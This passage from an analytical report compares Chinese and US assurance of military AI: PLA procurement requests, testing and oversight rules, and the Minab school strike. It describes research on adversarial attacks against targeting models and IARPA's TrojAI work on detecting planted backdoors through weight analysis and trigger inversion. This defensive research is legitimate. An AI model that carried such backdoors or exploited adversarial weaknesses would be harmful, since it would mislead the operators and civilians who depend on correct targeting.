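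The collection contains no classified purchases and no major weapons systems. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by technique or task, because many were too vague or covered several at once. The requests are no longer online, and the study quotes them without identifying the documents, so outsiders can't check the quotations or do their own count.

### What the buyers wanted

Many requests were for decision-support software, which gathers information and suggests what to do. One buyer wanted a program to sort news events by time, place and circumstances and predict how they would develop. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The targeting requests were mostly for finding, locating and tracking objects with cameras, radar or sonar, and many dealt with ships and submarines. Other buyers asked for deepfake generators,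 translation from Ukrainian, and security systems for bases, including one with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones.

Some buyers set precise standards. One request for surveillance cameras demanded an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, a supplier would need 30 million trials without an error to support a claim that its cameras met this standard. Comparing photographs of about 7,750 people with one another would provide that many trials, but they would not be independent. None of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues quote contains such a figure. PLA buyers may not set one for targeting software, or they may give it to bidders privately.

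### How often they ask for assurance

Probasco and colleagues describe no requests for explainable AI or for testing a target recognition model against adversarial examples. In a companion study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. They describe about 25 of these contracts, four of which mention verification, uncertainty or adversarial targets. They chose these examples to show who supplies the PLA, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole set, but the four contracts show that the PLA pays for some work of this kind.

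The table lists the closest matches from both studies.

| Concern | Closest request or contract | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | None described | |
| Robustness | Contract with Beijing Jiaotong University to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and build a verification environment | Which system it is for |
| Adversarial attack | Contract with Tsinghua University for "AI adversarial" virtual targets for drones | Whether the targets test the drones' software or serve another purpose |
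| Decoys and camouflage | Requests to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and to spot camouflaged people | Whether the software would also reject decoys |
| Testing | Contract with Rainbow UAV Technology for ways to verify the performance of a sensor payload on the Rainbow-4 drone | Whether anyone independent checks the results, since the same company makes Rainbow drones |
| Backdoors | Request for AI tools to detect cyber backdoors | Whether they search trained models or only networks |

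The fourth contract, worth almost $700,000, paid Northwestern Polytechnical University to design and verify an unnamed algorithm.

Requests for assurance therefore seem uncommon, but nobody has published a count. CSET's researchers could probably produce one, since their keyword list includes the Chinese for "explainability", "adversarial training" and "malicious sample". The engineering notices they set aside may also include some requests for test equipment. The PLA has its own test centres and testing rules, so it may do much of this work in-house.

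Most of the purchases in the table would help a weapon work against an enemy. Neither study describes a request for software that limits what a weapon may do without human approval.

### Cheap contracts with short deadlines

Many of the requests gave suppliers only three to six months to finish, and most had small budgets. The 2,090 award notices that list a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Contracts with state-owned companies averaged about $747,000, compared with about $170,000 for companies that report no state ownership.

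Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is experimenting, with low expectations for each project. If so, the small contracts are a form of caution. The PLA could buy ten prototypes at $170,000 each for $1.7 million and drop any that fail before soldiers depend on them. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which suggests that the buyers want to avoid some risks.

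The same deadlines could instead reflect haste. To complete 300 live trials in three months, a supplier would have to run more than three a day from the first day, leaving no time to build the system. A supplier can run software on recorded data overnight, but a three-month project can't include both summer haze and winter snow. Under pressure from Xi to intelligentize faster, a unit might accept any system that works in a demonstration on the day of delivery.

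Some of the contracts probably fit neither explanation. A base that orders cameras, number-plate readers and translation glasses is buying finished products, for which three months is an ordinary delivery time.

Price and deadline alone don't show whether the PLA is being cautious or hasty, so the best evidence would come from what happens after delivery. Acceptance reports would show whether testers used jamming, decoys and unfamiliar ground, and whether the supplier ran its own tests. It would also help to know what share of prototypes the PLA abandons. If a third of them worked under realistic conditions and the PLA ordered more of about a third, that would suggest its tests were filtering out the failures. If it ordered more of 80% instead, it would be fielding many systems that don't work. A documented case of the PLA testing a system and refusing to field it would be stronger evidence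 of caution than any journal article.

In the award notices, CSET found 1,560 organizations that won a contract but only 338 that won two or more. This would be consistent with the PLA dropping most of its experiments, but it is weak evidence. A second contract may be for a different product, and McFaul and colleagues point out that a successful supplier can get follow-on work through contracts that are never made public.

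The PLA kept buying more AI despite any doubts it had. It published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about a fifth.

### Research on weapons, reported use in warehouses

The RAND study by Wang and colleagues draws on journals and news reports up to July 2025, not on purchases. Most of the research it reviews aims to speed up the kill chain. PLA authors write about detecting small targets, tracking ships, guiding missiles and working out whether an approaching drone is an attacker or a decoy. Faster decisions and groups of AI-controlled machines that work together are two of the PLA's main ambitions, but Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of them and no concrete use.

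The PLA's army, navy and air force all say that local units use AI to manage warehouses. Logistics would be a sensible place for a cautious military to start, because mistakes there do less harm than mistakes with weapons. However, Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much detail as logistics, so the PLA may be using AI in weapons without publicity.

Tang Xueqin and colleagues at the engineering university of the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force propose AI that would adjust deliveries to the needs of a battle. They write that this is not yet achievable, partly because the algorithms are not reliable enough.

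The PLA has responded more visibly to poor AI literacy than to the other challenges that Wang and colleagues report. In June 2025 it turned an NUDT college into a separate university for its Information Support Force, with degree courses in subjects such as big data and intelligent vision. PLA authors have also proposed standard AI courses, a library of teaching cases, and temporary postings to large civilian construction projects, where personnel could practise working with AI.

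The most relevant item on vulnerabilities is a 2024 framework by scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. It suggests that someone in the PLA wants to rate these systems by their weaknesses. Wang and colleagues don't report whether anyone has applied the framework or whether a poor rating has any consequences.

They argue that AI is well suited to spotting and classifying targets but lacks the understanding of the world that many tactical decisions require. They also warn that if the PLA relied on such software to approve strikes, it would give its enemies a new weakness to exploit. Their assessment was of models from late 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

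### Distrust of officers

In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that the PLA is interested in decision-support software partly because China's leaders do not trust its chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-moving war. Software that anticipates an enemy's moves might make up for PLA officers' lack of combat experience.

The PLA's phrase "five incapables" supports the first part of this argument, that the PLA distrusts its officers. It refers to officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. The second part, that this distrust drives the purchases, is an inference. Bresnick and his co-authors quote no request that gives weak officers as the reason for buying software. In the February study they make the same argument, citing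 an earlier article by Bresnick. Other armies also buy decision aids, because their staff receive more information than they can read, so the PLA would probably want such software even if its officers were excellent.

If the argument is right, trust in AI depends partly on distrust of people. A leader may buy software he doesn't consider reliable if he thinks it is more reliable than his officers. A program that makes the right decision 70% of the time would look attractive to a leader who believes his officers are right 60% of the time, but dangerous to one whose officers are right 85% of the time.

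Comparing the average accuracy of officers and software can also mislead. Suppose officers are right in 65% of ordinary situations and 45% of unexpected ones, while the software is right in 75% and 15%. If one situation in ten is unexpected, the software is right 69% of the time and the officers 63%. The officers do better once more than a quarter of situations are unexpected, and an enemy would try to create as many unexpected situations as possible.

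Bresnick and his co-authors also see a danger of escalation. Some of the requested software would draw on news and social media, which an enemy could flood with false signals. Leaders who relied on the software's analysis might then misread a crisis.

The requests contain more direct evidence of distrust in people. Buyers asked for tools to search phones for signs of gambling, detect attempts to reach foreign websites, and score "personnel" by the dangerous sites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues can't tell whether all these tools were meant for soldiers or for civilians as well.

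### Reports of systems in service

A few systems are clearly in use. McFaul and colleagues report that the PLA Rocket Force has flown the TB-001, a combat drone made by Sichuan Tengden, on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. They don't describe which of the drone's decisions are automated, so their report is weaker evidence that the PLA has AI in service than that it has the drone in service. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, China has also placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, and PLA personnel train with AI that simulates battlefields and models how an opponent might behave.

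The article goes further and says that the PLA "is delivering" on its AI plans, but its first example is a drone swarm that the PLA is still developing. The same authors wrote in February 2026 that they could not tell whether the requests had produced workable systems that the PLA adopted. In April McFaul and Bresnick repeated that procurement documents can't support comprehensive claims about adoption. They cite a 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles but don't report whether anyone delivered it.

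Some of the more striking claims rest on state media alone. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported that NUDT researchers had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. The drones reportedly flew in precise formation and divided up tasks such as scouting several targets at once. *PLA Daily* highlighted the "unmanned intelligent" forces at the September 2025 military parade. The parade showed that the unmanned vehicles exist, but not how well they find targets or navigate on their own.

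State media have also published pictures of armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

None of these accounts includes an error rate or a result under jamming. Such figures are most needed for the claim about 200 drones, because most drones in the war in Ukraine still had human pilots and did not coordinate with one another, according to Wang and colleagues.

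## How the United States assures its military AI, compared with China

The United States publishes rules for AI in weapons and has a testing office independent of the weapons' developers. Both safeguards are weaker or less certain than at the start of 2025, so the comparison with China depends on the date.

### Ethical principles and a directive on weapons

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, people remain answerable for what a system does, and developers try to limit unintended bias. Engineers must be able to follow how the system works, testers check it for a defined use, and operators can shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways. The last four principles match doubts that Bresnick recorded in Chinese journals about bias, explainability, reliability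 and controllability.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets based on the principles, including verification and real-time monitoring. The memo has limited force. It is not a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, points out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

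In 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) applies from design to use in battle. It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. Senior officials must review and approve most of these weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

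A weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions. If engineers change it after its operational trials, they must test it again to show that its safety features still work. China's public military rules do not specify whether an update requires a new trial.

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the department has never precisely defined. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of an operator who sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks nearby, since the operator chose a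 formation that no longer exists.

### Testers and research programmes

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works when soldiers use it. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, so officials who want to buy a weapon can't simply keep a bad result to themselves.

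DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find defences that work against many kinds of adversarial example, which Chinese engineers also study. The programme's main practical result was a set of free software tools. One of them, Armory, runs the same attacks against competing defences so that engineers can compare them fairly. DARPA passed the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office in 2024. The tools are public, so Chinese engineers can use them too.

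IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors in finished models. Research teams received collections of models, some with planted backdoors, and had to estimate the probability that each one was corrupted. The main result was that backdoors can be detected without knowing the trigger, using either weight analysis or trigger inversion. In weight analysis, a detector learns from many clean and corrupted models how their weights tend to differ. In trigger inversion, a program changes an input step by step until it finds a small pattern that reliably forces a wrong answer, which avoids testing every possible trigger. Neither method is guaranteed to work. Weight analysis may fail on a type of model that the detector was not trained on, and trigger inversion is harder with language models because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed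 gradually.

American experts have also described gaps similar to those Chinese authors complain about. A 2023 National Academies study, which the Air Force requested, found that the service was in the early stages of adopting modern AI and had no standard, repeatable way to test it. Xu Chenhua had made a similar complaint about Chinese standards in 2020. The National Academies committee wanted a senior official to take charge of AI testing and red teams to attack systems as an enemy would. The American study carries extra weight because an outside body examined a named service and published its findings.

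### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, to give up every function that the law does not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) describes the other functions as redundant or non-essential. The office had 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and the order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

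In July 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported a watchdog's finding that, because of staff cuts, weapons were reaching soldiers with "undocumented shortfalls". Soldiers can sometimes work around a weakness they know about, but they trust a weapon too much when its weaknesses are undocumented. A month later, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived older reports in *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents*.

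Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy for what the administration now calls the Department of War (2026) puts speed first. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could apparently waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, but not the law that created DOT&E.

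The strategy also calls for the newest commercial models to reach soldiers within 30 days of public release. If testers needed 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1%, they would have to run 100 a day. That is easy when a program can mark the model's answers to stored questions, but hardly possible with live aircraft. The strategy's leading projects had six months to produce a first demonstration, about as long as the longer deadlines in many PLA requests.

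The strategy memo does not list "responsible AI" or ethics among the blockers, though Defense One (2026) read it as doing so. A separate passage does, however, redefine responsible AI as free of "ideological 'tuning'" and of company policies that limit lawful military use. Hegseth did not withdraw the 2020 principles by name, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, so it is unclear how much of the old meaning of responsible AI still applies.

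Better testing can be compatible with faster delivery. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with those of leading companies, which test repeatedly while they develop a product. GAO made 13 recommendations and expected wider use of these methods to speed up purchases.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which stresses assurance more than Hegseth's strategy does. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended conditions. Like Xi's 2018 phrase about security, reliability and controllability, the list omits explainability and predictability. Trump ordered standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. He also wanted contracts to ensure that no company can switch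 off a system the military depends on. Chinese industry had feared similarly losing access to American software.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No public report up to early December shows that it did.

| Rule or body | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) | Not withdrawn by name, but officials must align them with the January 2026 strategy |
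| Responsible AI memo (2021) | GAO still measures projects against it; it was never a binding instruction |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The last version known to be in force; a replacement is overdue or unpublished |
| National Security Memorandum-25 (2024), the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| DOT&E (1983) | Still required by law, with about half its former staff |

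Some members of Congress want firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so that a waiver board could not set it aside. The draft would require records of how a system selected its targets and a repository of failures and near misses. It would also require DOT&E, which faces a proposed budget cut, to check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

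Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update risked friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might cause such an incident on purpose (Gallego 2026). Chinese authors rarely discuss this danger. If a deceived American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces. This political damage could hurt the United States more than the weapon's failure to hit its intended target.

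The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with deadlines for guidance, careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. The command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

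### How far projects follow the rules

In October 2026, GAO published a rare account of US practice. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and GAO surveyed officials from ten of them, including tools that identify targets. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the six tenets of 2021. But four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in service.

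Ten projects are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work, so they had a reason to make it look good. The staffing figures are harder to dispute. The division that teaches the Pentagon about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, and by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts.

### The strike on the school in Minab

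On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the death toll at about 120 children. It also reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It is well established that Maven had a part in the campaign, but not what it contributed to the school strike.

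Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

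The suspected causes could all be true at once, but they need different remedies. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a model could have processed the record correctly and still recommended the wrong target. Testing the model against noise or adversarial examples would not have found that fault. Testers would have to examine the whole process, including how often people check old entries. If officers ignored warnings, the remedy would be changes to training and command.

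The scale of the campaign made small error rates dangerous. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each needed an hour's review by one team, the military would need about 42 teams around the clock, though planners may have checked many targets before the war. Even if only one entry in 1,000 were out of date, there would be a 63% chance of at least one wrong target among 1,000. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

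The Minab strike also shows a limit of Directive 3000.09. The directive governs weapons, and Maven is software that helps people choose targets. If officers approved the school from a list that software had helped to prepare, and then sent a missile to fixed coordinates, the directive's review for autonomous weapons would probably not have applied. The 2020 principles do cover such software, and their traceability requirement should let investigators reconstruct what it recommended. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell whether investigators were able to do so.

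There is no known Chinese military commentary on Minab's lessons for reliability, though some may exist in Chinese. In Liu's summary, the lesson of the *PLA Daily* commentary on the Iran war was about speed instead.

### The two countries point by point

The last column of the table distinguishes cases with evidence from both countries from cases with an American rule or record but no public Chinese equivalent. China may still have a rule in the latter cases, since the PLA keeps many of its regulations secret.

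| Point | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | A directive on autonomous weapons, now under revision | General rules on testing equipment; no public rule on testing AI weapons | American rule, Chinese silence |
| Independent testers | DOT&E, which also reports to Congress | PLA test centres; no known office that reports outside the armed forces and the Party | American rule, Chinese silence |
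| Outside scrutiny | Congress, GAO, courts, the press and campaign groups | Oversight by the Party; indirect criticism in official media | Evidence from both |
| Combat data | More than two decades of operations | No large war since 1979 | Evidence from both |
| Attack and defence research | Named state programmes and military laboratories | Many papers from military and civilian universities | Evidence from both, except for secret work |
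| Record of failures | Incomplete, and shrinking since 2025 | No named AI system that failed its tests | American record, Chinese silence |

China's public statements about military AI are diplomatic and do not set rules for engineers, such as how many trials a missile needs. In 2021 China submitted a position paper to the United Nations that called for human control of AI weapons. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In NSPM-11, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He cites no evidence, and the lack of a published Chinese rule would not be evidence for the accusation. The public American record is also incomplete, since the same memorandum calls for a classified annex.

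Outsiders can't check whether anyone obeys a secret rule, however strict it is. The main American advantage is that an auditor can ask an official whether a project meets a published tenet. GAO did this and got some embarrassing answers. PLA inspectors may ask equally hard questions, but a commander above them can suppress the results, and no legislature or newspaper is free to uncover them. The American advantage shrinks as the Pentagon stops publishing test reports and makes accountability more internal. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 holds AI accountable to the military chain of command rather than to external regulators.

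The United States has more combat data than China, and Hegseth calls its two decades of operational data an advantage "that no other military can replicate". But much of that data comes from wars against insurgents, who had few warships and little jamming equipment, so it may be a poor guide to a war with China. Hegseth's strategy also suggests that American units hoard data, as Chinese authors say the PLA's services do. He ordered the American units to list what they hold within 30 days, and to justify within seven days any refusal to share it with the Chief Digital and AI Office.

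The two countries differ least in research. Both publish attacks as well as defences, and American teams have tested their work against NUDT's. By ASPI's count, China produces more of the highly cited papers on adversarial AI than the United States does. No PLA programme like the US programmes GARD and TrojAI is publicly known, though Chinese civilian state funds paid for NUDT's radar attack and the defence against it.

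The public record of failures is easy to misread because armies may disclose different shares of their failures. If one army has 20 serious AI failures and publishes five, while another has 40 and publishes none, a reader who counts only published cases would trust the second army's weapons more. Minab is known partly because journalists could question American officials, yet the official findings were still not public nine months later. A similar Chinese mistake in an exercise, with no foreign victims or witnesses, might never become public.
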